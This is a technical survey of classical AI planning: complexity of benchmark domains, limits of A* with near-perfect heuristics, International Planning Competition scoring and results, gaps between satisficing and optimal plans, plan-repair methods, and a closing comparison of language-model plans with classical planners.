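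However, no plan has only 22 actions. If the van visited each place once, it would have to reach A before B, B before C, and C before A, which is impossible. So it must visit at least one of these places twice, and the same applies to the loop through B, C and D. A second visit to B meets both requirements, and the route from the depot through B, C, A and D and back to B delivers everything in 23 actions.

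In general, the planner must find the smallest set of places that includes at least one from every loop. This is the feedback vertex set problem, which is NP-complete. With m places besides the depot and p parcels to move between them, a plan of at most 3m + 2p + K actions exists exactly when K places are enough. Here the limit is 12 + 10 + 1 = 23 actions. With 50 places there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, sets to choose from.

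Helmert (2006), in *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*, extended the analysis to later competitions. The main results of the two papers are:

| Finding any plan | Finding a shortest plan | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | Polynomial | Gripper, power supply restoration, dining philosophers, optical telegraphs |
| Polynomial | NP-hard | Logistics, Grid, Depots, Driverlog, Rovers, Satellite, Zenotravel, two simple elevator domains |
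| NP-hard | NP-hard | Mystery, FreeCell, Pipesworld, the full elevator domain |
| PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard | Airport |

Small changes to a domain can move it to another row. Mystery is a delivery domain with fuel limits. If each place has fuel for only one departure, a van with a parcel for every place needs a route that visits each place exactly once. Even deciding whether such a route exists is NP-complete. In Airport, where aircraft block one another on the taxiways, even the shortest plan can have exponentially many actions, so any planner then needs exponential time to write it down.

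A shortest plan is easy to find in power supply restoration, where the planner reconnects a damaged network. After the circuit breakers have opened, the planner opens every switch between a faulty line and one that can have power, then closes as few switches as possible to supply the rest. The last step is a minimum spanning tree problem, which well-known algorithms solve quickly.

Helmert observed that FF did best in domains where finding a plan is easy but finding a shortest one is hard. The optimal planners of the time faced an NP-hard problem that FF did not have to solve.

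### Plans within a fixed factor

A program may be able to find a good, though not necessarily optimal, plan in polynomial time. For example, delivering parcels one by one with a single van takes at most four actions per parcel. Every plan needs at least two actions per parcel, to load and unload it, so this method never takes more than twice as many actions as an optimal plan.

Helmert, Mattmüller and Röger (2006), in *Approximation Properties of Planning Benchmarks*, sorted the domains of the first four competitions by the best guarantee of this kind, using four standard classes:

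- PO contains the domains where a polynomial algorithm finds an optimal plan.
- APX also allows domains where a polynomial algorithm stays within some fixed factor of the optimum. Logistics, Depots, Zenotravel and block stacking belong here.
- Poly-APX allows the factor to grow polynomially with the size of the task.
- NPO, the broadest class, requires no such guarantee.

The proof that shortest plans are hard to find in Rovers and Satellite uses the set covering problem, which is to find the fewest groups that together include every item. The same construction limits how close to the shortest length a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee its plans will be.

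Each of these algorithms is specific to one domain, and a general planner does not have them. Helmert (2006) notes in *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice* that general planners still have serious difficulty with transport tasks that have a very simple structure.

Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, asked when a general planner can exploit this kind of structure. He assumed that FF's enforced hill-climbing uses the ideal estimate h⁺, the length of a shortest relaxed plan. In 12 of the 30 domains he studied, including Gripper and Logistics, each of the algorithm's breadth-first searches then finds a state with a lower estimate within a fixed number of steps, regardless of task size.

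In Logistics, each of FF's breadth-first searches goes at most two actions deep, because the van needs at most one drive before it can usefully load or unload something. If h⁺ is 100 at the start and each state has 50 possible actions, each search generates at most 50 + 50² = 2,550 states. Every search lowers h⁺ by at least 1, so FF needs at most 100 searches and generates at most 255,000 states.

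FF's search is therefore polynomial in these domains, apart from the time needed to compute h⁺, which is NP-hard. FF actually approximates h⁺, and Hoffmann's experiments suggest that the approximation largely keeps the favorable properties of h⁺ in many domains. In six of the other domains, the search can enter dead ends that h⁺ does not reveal, such as a state in Mystery where the van has used up the fuel it needs.

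### A* with an almost perfect estimate

Gripper and Logistics are easy for FF with an ideal h⁺, but A* can need exponential time on them even with a far more accurate estimate. In *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, Helmert and Röger (2007) considered tasks where every action costs 1 and gave A* an estimate equal to the true remaining cost minus a constant c, or 0 where that would be negative.

For a state on an optimal plan, the path cost g and the true remaining cost add up to C*, the cost of an optimal plan. If the heuristic underestimates the remaining cost by 1, the state's f value is C* − 1. A* must expand every reachable state with f below C*, including every non-goal state on any optimal plan.

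In Gripper, where a two-armed robot carries n balls to another room, almost half of all states lie on optimal plans if n is even, and all but two do if n is odd. The total number of states follows from what the robot is carrying:

- If its arms are empty, each ball can be in either room, which gives 2ⁿ arrangements.
- If it carries one ball, there are n choices of ball, 2 of arm and 2ⁿ⁻¹ arrangements of the other balls.
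- If it carries two, there are n(n − 1) ways to fill the arms and 2ⁿ⁻² arrangements of the rest.

The robot can be in either room, which doubles the sum. With four balls there are 2 × (16 + 64 + 48) = 256 states.

A shortest plan for four balls has 11 actions: four to pick up the balls, four to put them down and three moves between rooms. The robot carries two balls on each trip, so each room always has an even number of balls, if carried balls count as being in the robot's room. This is true of 128 states, half of the total. All of them lie on optimal plans except the two where every ball is in one room and the robot is in the other. A* must expand every state on an optimal plan except the goal, which makes 125 states.

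The states with an odd number of balls in each room lie on plans of 13 actions. If the heuristic's error is 2, their f is 11, and A* does not have to expand them. If the error is 3, their f is 10, and A* also has to expand all of them except the eight that take at least 11 steps to reach. In total, it then has to expand 246 of the 256 states, hardly fewer than breadth-first search would.

| Balls | Shortest plan | Reachable states | Expansions with an error of 1 or 2 | Expansions with an error of 3 or more |
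|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 256 | 125 | 246 |
| 6 | 17 | 1,856 | 925 | 1,842 |
| 8 | 23 | 11,776 | 5,885 | 11,758 |
| 20 | 59 | 243 million | 122 million | 243 million |
| 42 | 125 | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ |

The restarting anytime search described earlier found an optimal plan for 42 balls in less than a second. At a million expansions per second, A* would need about 66 years to prove that plan optimal, even with an estimate only one step too low.

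Helmert and Röger proved similar results for block stacking and a simple elevator domain. When the task is to move the top block of a tower to the bottom, A* with a heuristic error of 1 must expand 254 states for 8 blocks and 2,605,384 for 14. Their state counts for competition tasks also grew exponentially in Gripper and the elevator domains. The counts for block stacking and Logistics were less conclusive but seemed to follow the same trend.

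A 1977 theorem by Ira Pohl had suggested the opposite, showing that A* needs only linearly many expansions when its heuristic has a constant error. His proof assumed a single goal state and only one path to each state, whereas in Gripper the robot can reach the same state by moving the balls in many orders.

Real estimates are usually much less accurate than this analysis assumes. Helmert and Mattmüller (2008) found in *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains* that h⁺ and sums of pattern databases usually give estimates proportional to the true cost, so the error grows with the task. For 42 balls, h⁺ is 85, 40 below the true cost. In the benchmark domains where finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the error below a constant unless P = NP.

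### Pruning, and Ruml's objection

Helmert and Röger concluded that optimal planners need something other than better estimates. One option is to treat symmetric states as the same. Because the balls in Gripper are interchangeable, as are the robot's arms, a planner only has to track which room the robot is in, how many balls it is carrying and how many are in each room. This leaves 6n states for n balls, or 252 for 42 balls, and optimality becomes easy to prove.

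Another option is to ignore reorderings of independent actions. If a robot has to reverse ten separate stacks of two blocks, it can work on them in any order and switch between them at any time, so exponentially many states lie on optimal plans. A planner that fixes the order avoids most of these states. Scorpion already does some pruning of this kind.

An exact estimate would also remove the problem. A method by Nissim, Hoffmann and Helmert in ICAPS's *HDIP proceedings* (2011) computes exact estimates in polynomial time in some domains where optimal planning is easy.

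Ruml rejects the first two remedies, arguing that detecting symmetries and reorderings "only fixes modeling errors" and that suboptimal search is the practical answer. The criticism is fair for Gripper, since the modeler could have recorded the number of balls in each room instead of naming every ball. It is less convincing for reorderings, because many real tasks consist of separate jobs.

Ruml's heading for this argument, "Optimal Search is Provably Impractical", also goes further than the theorem, which applies to A* and related algorithms that rely only on expansions and admissible estimates, not to symbolic search or SAT planning. His conclusion has better support in domains such as Logistics. If every parcel has a different origin and destination, there may be little symmetry to remove, and finding a shortest plan is still NP-hard whatever method the planner uses.

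### Actions that cost nothing

Action costs can make optimal planning even harder, in a way that PSPACE-completeness does not capture. In *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning*, Aghighi and Bäckström used parameterized complexity, which measures running time by both the size of the task and a second number, here the cost limit k. They asked how hard the problem is when the task is large but k is small.

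If every cost is a positive whole number, a plan of cost at most k has at most k actions. With 100 available actions and k = 3, a planner can try all 1,010,100 sequences of one, two or three actions (100 + 100² + 100³). For any fixed k, this takes polynomial time, though the exponent rises with k. Aghighi and Bäckström proved that planning with positive whole-number costs is W[2]-complete, as hard as finding a plan of at most k actions. Researchers believe that the exponent must rise with k in any algorithm for such problems.

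If actions can have zero cost, the problem is para-NP-hard, which here means NP-hard even for a single fixed value of k. The proof sets every action's cost to 0 and requires a plan of cost 0. Every plan meets this requirement, however long, so the problem becomes deciding whether the task has any plan at all.

Fractional costs have the same effect. If every action costs 1/1,000, a plan of cost 1 can have 1,000 actions. Multiplying the costs by 1,000 turns them into whole numbers but raises the limit k from 1 to 1,000, so k is no longer small.

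Zero-cost actions occur in practice, as in the elevator task for which SymK returned some extremely long plans. A satisficing planner can count steps instead of cost and ignore the long plans, but an optimal planner cannot dismiss a plan just because it is long, since thousands of zero-cost actions might replace one high-cost action.

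## What the International Planning Competition shows

Since 1998, the International Planning Competition has measured how many tasks planners solve in half an hour. This complements complexity theory, which describes how the work grows with the size of a task. The organizers run every planner with the same time and memory limits, on tasks they keep secret until they announce the results.

### How the aims got separate tracks

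In the first three competitions, all planners competed together. According to Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024) in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, planners that guarantee minimum-cost plans have had their own track since 2004. The others compete in the satisficing track.

Organizers changed how they measured plan quality in 2008. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2004 and 2006 they counted the domains in which a planner beat all its rivals. The 2008 score depended only on plan cost, not on speed. In 2014, organizers added the agile track to encourage planners for real-time applications, according to *What You Always Wanted to Know*, a report on that year's competition by Vallati, Chrpa and McCluskey (2018).

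The competition added a cost-bounded track in 2018. *An Overview of the International Planning Competition* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2019) describes how the organizers chose the cost limits. Very loose limits would have made the track similar to the agile one, and limits equal to the optimal cost, C*, would have required optimal plans without requiring proof that they were optimal. The organizers settled on two tight limits per task. In 2023, the only classical tracks were optimal, satisficing and agile. No classical track has required planners to find a plan within a guaranteed factor of the optimal cost or to find a set of plans.

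### How the tracks score a planner

In the **optimal track**, a planner earns 1 point for each task it solves optimally within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise. In 2014, a planner would have lost all its points in a domain for returning a suboptimal plan there, and would have been disqualified for doing so in two domains, but no planner returned a suboptimal plan.

The **satisficing track** scores each task by the ratio C*/C described earlier, where C* is the cost of a reference plan and C is the cost of the planner's best plan. The courier's route through X therefore scores 8/12 = 0.67. The time limit is again 30 minutes. A planner that solves two tasks at twice the reference cost scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, as does a planner that matches the reference cost on one task and fails on the other. Finding a plan within twice the reference cost therefore earns at least as many points as later improvements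 to that plan can add.

In the **agile track**, a plan found within a second earns 1 point. After that, a plan found in t seconds earns

1 − log(t)/log(300),

so the score falls to 0 at the limit of 5 minutes. A plan found in 10 seconds earns 0.60 and one found in a minute earns 0.28. Each doubling of the time costs 0.12 points, whether from 2 seconds to 4 or from 100 to 200.

In the cost-bounded track, a planner earned 1 point for each plan within the cost limit. If the courier problem had been set twice, with limits of 8 and 10, a planner that found only the route through Y would have earned 1 of the 2 points.

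Older versions of the quality and speed scores depended on which other planners took part. In 2014, a plan that took 10 seconds to find earned 0.5 points if the fastest planner needed 1 second, but only 0.33 if the fastest needed 0.1 seconds. The quality score likewise compared each plan's cost with the lowest cost any competing planner achieved. A new entrant could therefore reverse the ranking of two others.

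| Planner | Cost, task 1 | Cost, task 2 | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| B | 12 | 16 | 0.83 + 1 = 1.83 | 0.83 + 0.5 = 1.33 |

B leads at first, but A leads once the third planner has entered, although neither has changed its plans.

The 2023 organizers looked for reference plans independently of the participants. They found optimal plans for most tasks, and plans at least as good as any participant's for most of the others. For the very few remaining tasks, they had to use the best participant's plan. If a reference plan has a cost of 10 when the true optimum is 8, every planner's score on that task is 25% too high. This doesn't change the planners' ranking on that task, but it gives the task too much weight in the total score.

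### The classical results of 2023

The 2023 competition used seven new domains and received 65 entries. The organizers also ran some existing planners as baselines.

| Track | Winner | Baseline | Best score in each domain, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Ragnarok, 77 | Uninformed search, 50 | 80 |
| Satisficing | Scorpion Maidu, 71.86 | LAMA, 68.76 | 92.94 |
| Agile | DecStar, 40.25 | LAMA's first search, 40.28 | 51.63 |

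The last column adds up the highest score that Fišer and Pommerening list for each domain. A user who picked the strongest planner for every domain would have got this total.

In the optimal track, uninformed search, which has no heuristic, solved 65% as many tasks as the winner. The ratio was similar in 2018, when uninformed search solved 84 tasks and the winner solved 126. These counts understate the value of a heuristic. If each task in a domain takes twice as long as the one before, a planner that is 32 times faster solves only five more tasks.

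Uninformed search also beat the LM-cut baseline, which solved 34 tasks. Half of the gap came from Rubik's Cube, where uninformed search solved 8 tasks and LM-cut none. The domain relies on conditional effects, which occur only if some condition holds. For example, turning a face of the cube moves a piece only if the piece is on that face. Half of the competitors had little or no support for such effects. CEGAR++ came fifth with 65 tasks, none of them from this domain. The four planners above it each solved 10 tasks there, and CEGAR++ would have come second if it had done the same.

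In the satisficing track, only three entries scored higher than LAMA, a planner first released in 2008. The version tested had won the 2011 competition and was included as a baseline, so it was not eligible for an award.

Scorpion Maidu shared first place with Levitron, which scored 71.79. Levitron combines Scorpion Maidu with Powerlifted, a planner that works directly with general actions such as "drive from one place to another" instead of first listing every possible drive. The combination gained 1.86 points in a protein-folding domain and lost 2 in Slitherlink, a logic puzzle.

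In the agile track, LAMA beat DecStar by only 0.03 points, a lead it would have lost by taking 12 seconds instead of 10 on a single task. Two of the seven domains, quantum circuits and Rubik's Cube, supplied three quarters of LAMA's points. But LAMA had also done well in 2018, when it came second in the agile track and seventh in the satisficing track.

### Which comparisons are fair

Taitler and colleagues report that every domain had the same number of tasks, so each had the same maximum score. Domains in the satisficing track must have had at least 20 tasks each, since one planner scored 19.67 on quantum circuits and a task is worth at most 1 point. With 20 tasks in each of the seven domains, the track would have had 140 tasks. If the optimal track was the same size, Ragnarok solved 55% of its tasks.

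Ragnarok's score of 77 in the optimal track can't be compared directly with Scorpion Maidu's 71.86 in the satisficing track, because the two tracks used different tasks and the satisficing score also deducts points for plan cost. In Labyrinth, where a robot escapes from a maze that keeps changing, Ragnarok solved 8 tasks, while the three best planners in the satisficing track scored 0.

The satisficing and agile tracks used the same tasks, which makes comparing a planner's results between them fairer. In Labyrinth, LAMA earned 1 point in the satisficing track, which allowed 30 minutes per task, and none in the agile track, which allowed 5. Neither track's score is a count of solved tasks. A satisficing score of 10 could mean 10 plans as good as the reference or 20 plans with twice the reference cost. Slitherlink is an exception because all its valid plans are optimal, so Scorpion Maidu's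 6 points mean it solved 6 tasks.

The 2018 cost-bounded track compared optimal and satisficing techniques more directly, because planners using either kind faced the same tasks under the same rule. Fast Downward Stone Soup, a portfolio of satisficing searches, won by solving 87 tasks. LAMA solved 62, and Complementary2, which had solved two fewer tasks than the winner of the optimal track, solved 61. Coles and colleagues concluded that satisficing techniques were generally stronger, even when the cost limit was the optimal cost. This supports the view that much of an optimal planner's work goes into proving that its plan is optimal.

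Most entries in that track were planners from the optimal or agile tracks, adapted to return only plans within the limit. The organizers saw a lot of room for algorithms designed for cost limits. One such algorithm, expected effort search, solved 66 of the track's tasks in later tests by Fickert and colleagues, though it ran as a single search rather than a portfolio.

### Portfolios and the meaning of a win

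Portfolios won three of the four classical tracks in 2018, and entrants described 25 of the 65 planners submitted in 2023 as portfolios. The way organizers scale the tasks helps portfolios. If each task takes twice as long as the one before, a planner that gets 15 minutes instead of 30 loses only about one task per domain. A second planner can use the other 15 minutes to solve tasks in domains where the first one fails.

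Portfolios work less well when speed counts. If the first planner in an agile portfolio runs for a minute without success, the second can earn at most 0.28 points. In 2018, a planner based on novelty search won the agile track, which portfolios did not dominate.

Taitler and colleagues describe two objections to portfolios. A portfolio of A and B can beat A even if most of its performance comes from A, so the credit may go to the wrong people. It is also harder to learn why a portfolio succeeded than why a single method did. The organizers still allowed portfolios because they saw no clear way to define them. LAMA runs several searches with several heuristics, yet few researchers call it a portfolio. A ban on loose combinations would only have encouraged authors to interweave the same methods more tightly.

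The number of entries overstates the variety in the field. The 65 entries in 2023 came from 24 code bases, and one person had contributed to 34 of the entries. Bugs also affected the results. For example, one version of the Hapori planner solved 56 tasks in the optimal track but scored 0 in the other two because of a bug.

When Fišer and Pommerening presented the results, they asked researchers not to treat the winners as the state of the art and everything else as outdated, or to assume that every future paper must include a comparison with the winners. Seven domains cannot represent all planning tasks, and a different selection could have produced different winners.

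The results by domain support this warning, though less clearly in the optimal track, where Ragnarok was within one task of the best result in every domain. In the satisficing track, picking the best planner for each domain would have raised the winning score by 29%. Another version of Hapori came 18th in that track, counting the baseline, but scored 14.14 in Labyrinth, where no other planner scored more than 4. For tasks like those in Labyrinth, it is a better choice than either winner.

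### The numeric tracks of 2023 and 2026

In numeric planning, a state can also contain quantities, such as the amount of fuel in a van. The competition had combined numeric with temporal planning before, but 2023 was the first year with a separate numeric track. The track used the same three aims and scoring formulas as the classical tracks, and it had 20 domains of 20 tasks each.

The results resembled those of the classical tracks. In the satisficing track, no competitor beat the baseline, a greedy best-first search with published heuristics. In the optimal track, the winning planners proved notably more plans optimal than the baseline did. The evidence is limited because only two teams took part, with a total of six planners.

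The International Planning Competition's numeric tracks returned in 2026, again with the three aims. Percassi (2026) announced them in *IPC 2026 Numeric Track* as part of ICAPS, the field's main conference. That year's rules allow each team at most two versions of a planner per track, which must differ in more than minor settings. Heidelberg University's *Count Downward* describes a family of planners, including portfolios, that entered all three tracks.

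The ICAPS program lists a session for the competition results on July 1, 2026, and Oxford Robotics Institute's *GOALS@ICAPS Recap* confirms that the organizers presented them at the conference, but neither gives scores. Percassi's announcement mentions no classical track. Different people organize each track more or less independently, and a track takes place only if someone volunteers to run it.

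### Twenty-five years of planners on the same tasks

LAMA's results in 2023 raised the question of whether satisficing planning had progressed since 2011. Competition results are hard to compare across years because the domains change. Lequen and colleagues therefore collected 29 successful planners from 1998 to 2023, adapted the old code to modern computers, and ran them all on the same tasks. They left out the SGPlan planners because the 2008 entry had relied on hidden knowledge of particular domains.

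The tasks came from 42 domains that the competition had used up to 2018. Many of the original tasks are too easy for modern planners, so the researchers used newly generated sets with larger ones. Each planner had 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per task. These planners each set a new record when they appeared:

| Planner | Year | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| BlackBox2 | 1998 | 42 |
| Fast Forward (FF) | 2000 | 537 |
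| LAMA 2008 | 2008 | 644 |
| LAMA 2011 | 2011 | 781 |
| Mercury | 2014 | 819 |
| Saarplan | 2018 | 926 |
| Levitron | 2023 | 953 |

In the study, no planner from the 2002, 2004 or 2006 competitions solved as many tasks as FF. Since 2008, every competition has produced a new record, which Lequen and colleagues call steady progress. Levitron solved 22% more tasks than LAMA 2011. The latest gain was the smallest, at 27 more tasks after five years.

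Older planners beat newer ones in some domains. Saarplan had the best or joint-best result in 17 domains, compared with 14 for Levitron. In Scanalyzer, a domain from 2008, System R from 2000 solved all 30 tasks, while almost no other planner solved more than 20. In Satellite, SimPlanner from 2002 solved about twice as many tasks as recent planners.

LAMA 2011 was 172 tasks behind Levitron in this study but only about 3 points behind it in the 2023 satisficing track. The 2023 domains, none of which were in the study, may have suited LAMA. Coles and colleagues observed in 2018 that LAMA was very stable on domains with conditional effects, which were common in 2023.

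Lequen and colleagues removed all action costs, because some of the older planners could not handle them, and compared planners only by the number of tasks they solved. They reasoned that this was the one measure all the planners were designed to maximize. This measure favors some planners over others. DecStar, which won the agile track in 2023, gave up landmarks to gain speed, which reduced the number of tasks it could solve in some domains. It solved 801 tasks, only 20 more than LAMA 2011.

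The study therefore shows that planners have become better at finding a plan within half an hour. It did not measure whether plan quality has improved, and it included no optimal planners.

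## How far satisficing plans fall from the optimum

A satisficing plan may cost the same as an optimal one or many times as much. Users can't infer the size of this gap from competition scores, because the scores combine plan cost with the number of tasks a planner solves.

### No limit in the worst case

On the courier's task with stops X, Y and Z, greedy search takes the route through X because the estimate there is only 1. Suppose the road from X to G costs M instead of 3, and the estimates stay the same. Greedy search still expands S and X and returns the route through X, which now costs 9 + M. The best route, through Z, still costs 8, so the ratio is

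(9 + M) / 8.

This factor is 1.5 when M is 3, 13.6 when M is 100, and more than 100 when M is 800. It grows without limit as M increases. The heuristic is consistent for all these values, so consistency doesn't guarantee a bound for greedy search as it does for weighted A*.

Exact estimates wouldn't help either, because greedy search ignores the cost of reaching a state. In the original task, the true remaining cost is 3 at X and 6 at both Y and Z, so greedy search would still choose X. If the drive from S to X cost 1,000, its plan would cost 1,003, while the optimal plan would cost 8.

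A search that counts steps has the same weakness. All three stops are one step from the customer, so the step count gives the planner no basis for avoiding X, whatever the roads cost.

### Measured gaps

Measured satisficing plans range from optimal to more than eight times the optimum. The largest gap comes from Wilt and Ruml's search on number of steps in the 15-puzzle with very unequal move costs. In Gripper, the first plan for 42 balls had 165 steps, 32% more than the optimum of 125. In Holte and colleagues' tests of weighted A*, the median plan was usually optimal.

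*Automated Planning with Ontologies under Coherence Update Semantics* (Borgwardt, Nhu and Röger, 2025) compared greedy plans with optimal ones. An ontology is a set of background rules about a domain, such as the rule that a block with another block on top of it is blocked. The planner derives further facts from these rules after every action. Borgwardt and colleagues translated such tasks into ordinary planning tasks and gave each planner 30 minutes and 3 GiB of memory.

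The greedy plans came from greedy best-first search with a version of the FF heuristic. The optimal plans came from A* with a heuristic that only distinguishes goal states from all others, because the planning system's better admissible heuristics could not handle derived facts. Both searches produced plans in seven of the eight domains, and the greedy plans were optimal in five of these. The exceptions were a robot domain and Blocks, the block-stacking domain, where a greedy plan could be more than three times as long as the shortest.

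### Tasks without a known optimum

Comparisons like this leave out the tasks that are too hard for the optimal planner, which are the ones for which a user most needs a satisficing planner. In Blocks, greedy search solved all 34 tasks but A* solved only 15, so the factor of three does not cover the other 19. In TPSA, another of the eight domains, greedy search solved all 15 tasks and A* solved none. Across all domains, Borgwardt and colleagues could compare at most 115 of 159 tasks.

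The gap could be larger or smaller on these tasks. A longer plan leaves more room for detours, but a large task may consist of many easy parts that greedy search handles well.

For such tasks, researchers can still bound the gap using the best known plan and a proven lower bound on cost. If a greedy plan costs 30, the best known plan costs 20, and no plan costs less than 12, the greedy plan costs between 1.5 and 2.5 times the optimum.

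In some domains, a formula gives the optimal plan length even for tasks that no optimal planner could solve. In Gripper, the shortest plan for an even number n of balls has 3n − 1 actions. A plan in which the robot carries one ball at a time has 4n − 1, about a third more, however large the task is.

### Plans that handle one goal at a time

Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression*, studied plans of this kind on very large tasks. Generalized planning looks for a program that solves every task in a domain, instead of a plan for one task. Their planner, MOOSE, learns such a program from small training tasks. It finds an optimal plan for each goal of a task, one goal at a time, and works backwards through the plan to see which facts each step depends on.

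In one example, a robot in the kitchen has to fetch a cake from the backyard. It goes to the backyard, picks up the cake, returns to the kitchen and puts the cake down. The last action requires the robot to be in the kitchen with the cake in its hand. MOOSE replaces the cake and the kitchen with variables and gets the general rule that a robot holding an object at the place where it belongs should put it down. From the action before it, MOOSE gets a rule for going to that place first. A dog is also in the kitchen, but the rules don't include it because the plan doesn't depend on it.

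Across eight domains, MOOSE solved an average of 719.6 out of 720 test tasks, and LAMA solved 558. MOOSE's plans were better than LAMA's in five domains and worse in three, including Gripper. In training, the plan for each individual goal was optimal, but a plan that combines them may not be. Chen and colleagues describe a task with two goals, each reachable in two steps. Handling them separately takes four steps, but another route reaches both in three.

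They then let MOOSE learn from plans for two goals at once. These are the total plan lengths on the tasks that every version solved:

| Domain | One goal at a time | Up to two goals together | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 70,800 | 53,100 | −25.0% |
| Satellite | 21,923 | 18,080 | −17.5% |
| Ferry | 77,760 | 70,252 | −9.7% |
| Transport | 14,672 | 13,586 | −7.4% |
| Rovers | 2,027 | 1,902 | −6.2% |
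| Miconic | 6,293 | 6,158 | −2.1% |
| Logistics | 18,224 | 18,017 | −1.1% |
| Barman | 118,778 | 121,153 | +2.0% |

The Gripper result fits the formula, since carrying two balls per trip reduces the work from about four actions per ball to three. Learning from three goals at once brought little further improvement. The larger rule sets also took longer to apply, sometimes more than ten times as long.

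Good rules can also help an optimal planner. When Chen and colleagues restricted SymK to actions that MOOSE's rules suggest, it solved about 183 of 240 tasks, compared with 154 without the rules. The restriction could in principle exclude every optimal plan, but all the plans SymK returned in the tests were optimal.

### Redundant actions

Some plans contain actions that contribute nothing to the goal. A group of actions is redundant if the plan still works without them. Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2025), in *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning*, give an example with four blocks, A, B, C and D, all on the table. The goal is to have B on A, and the planner returns four actions:

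1. Pick up C.
2. Stack C on D.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on A.

The first two actions are redundant, so the plan is twice as long as necessary. But a program that tries to remove one action at a time can't shorten it. Without action 1, the robot arm has no block to stack on D. Without action 2, the arm is still holding C and cannot pick up B. Actions 3 and 4 are both necessary for the goal.

A program can quickly test whether a single action is redundant, but a plan with 100 actions has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, and deciding whether any of them is redundant is NP-complete. Eugene Fink and Qiang Yang proposed a faster, approximate method in 1992, and Hootan Nakhost and Martin Müller rediscovered it in 2010. The program removes one action, then every later action that has become impossible. If the remaining plan doesn't reach the goal, the program puts the removed actions back. In the example, removing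 action 1 makes action 2 impossible, so the program removes both. Actions 3 and 4 still reach the goal, and they form the shortest plan.

Removing redundant actions as soon as a program finds them can leave a plan longer than necessary. In an example with the same structure as one from Salerno and colleagues, three lamps are off and the goal is to have all three on. The plan is to switch on lamps 1 and 2 together, switch both off together, and then switch on lamps 1, 3 and 2 separately. The first two actions lead back to the start, so a program might remove them, which leaves three actions. Keeping only the first action and the one for lamp 3 reaches the goal in two actions.

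In 2014, Tomáš Balyo, Lukáš Chrpa and Asma Kilani improved the fast method by having it compare several groups of redundant actions and remove the group with the highest total cost. They also translated the problem of removing redundant actions into MaxSAT, in which a solver must satisfy all the required logical conditions and maximize the total weight of the optional ones it satisfies. The solution gives the lowest-cost plan obtainable by deleting actions from the original.

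Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2023), in *Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans using Classical Planning*, found the same minimum with an optimal planner. They turned the old plan into a new planning task with a counter that records the position in the plan. At each position, the planner can either perform the action at its normal cost or skip it at zero cost. For the four blocks, the lowest-cost solution skips actions 1 and 2 and performs the other two.

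The planner can keep some actions without considering whether to skip them. Only action 4 puts B on A, and only action 3 puts B in the robot's hand, so any shortened plan must include both. A quick test finds many necessary actions in advance. In one domain, it marked every action as necessary in some plans of more than 4,000 actions. In another, it found only 5 necessary actions in plans of more than 2,000, which left the planner with much more work.

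Salerno and colleagues tested their method on 700 plans that leading planners had produced for the agile tracks of 2014 and 2018. These are some of the results:

| Domain | Plans | Plans that became cheaper | Average saving in those plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking | 47 | 14 | 14.3% |
| Data network | 34 | 24 | 10.6% |
| Barman | 57 | 47 | 7.8% |
| Floortile | 47 | 44 | 6.8% |
| Transport | 53 | 43 | 3.8% |
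| Visitall | 60 | 17 | 0.5% |
| Openstacks | 53 | 0 | None |
| All 17 domains | 700 | 283 | 5.4% |

The saving averages only about 2% over all 700 plans. The best version of the method finished on 689 plans within 30 minutes each, and most took a few seconds or less.

The amount of waste depends heavily on the planner. Salerno and colleagues found in 2025 that half the actions in one planner's Data network plans were redundant, as were 55% of the actions in another planner's Hiking plans. With 55% of their actions redundant, plans are at least 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times as long as necessary. This calculation gives a minimum for the gap even when the optimum is unknown.

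### Re-planning parts of a plan

A plan without redundant actions can still be far from optimal. The courier's route through X has two actions, both necessary, yet it costs 50% more than the route through Z. To improve such a plan, a program has to replace actions or change their order.

Fazlul Hasan Siddiqui and Patrik Haslum published a method of this kind in 2015. It selects a section of the plan and runs a planner to find a lower-cost way to get the same result. If the planner finds one, the program inserts it into the plan and moves on to another section. The cost of the old section sets an upper limit for the new one, so bounded-cost search suits this task well.

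Suppose a robot in Gripper carries four balls to the other room one at a time. This plan uses 15 actions, and none of them is redundant. The first two trips, including the return between them, take 7 actions. A planner that works on this section alone can find a 5-action replacement, in which the robot picks up both balls, moves once and puts both down. The last two trips shrink from 7 actions to 5 in the same way. With the return between the two sections, the new plan has 5 + 1 + 5 = 11 actions, which is optimal.

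Each section is a much smaller task than the original, so even an optimal planner may solve it quickly. An anytime planner could find the same improvement by continuing to search, but it would have to search the whole task. However, a section that contains only one of the robot's trips has nothing to improve. Larger sections can reveal more mistakes but are harder to solve. A plan can also be suboptimal even if no single section has a better replacement.

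Researchers also combine the two approaches. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) applies two elimination methods to plans that leave the order of some actions open.

### Plans written by language models

Language models can write heuristics for a planner to use, and they can also write whole plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several models on 45 new tasks in each of eight domains. Each model had one attempt per task and could not use other software. A separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

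In a second test, the researchers replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings so that a model could not rely on the meanings of words such as "truck" or "drive". The renaming does not affect a classical planner.

| Program | Valid plans, of 360 | With random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
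| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

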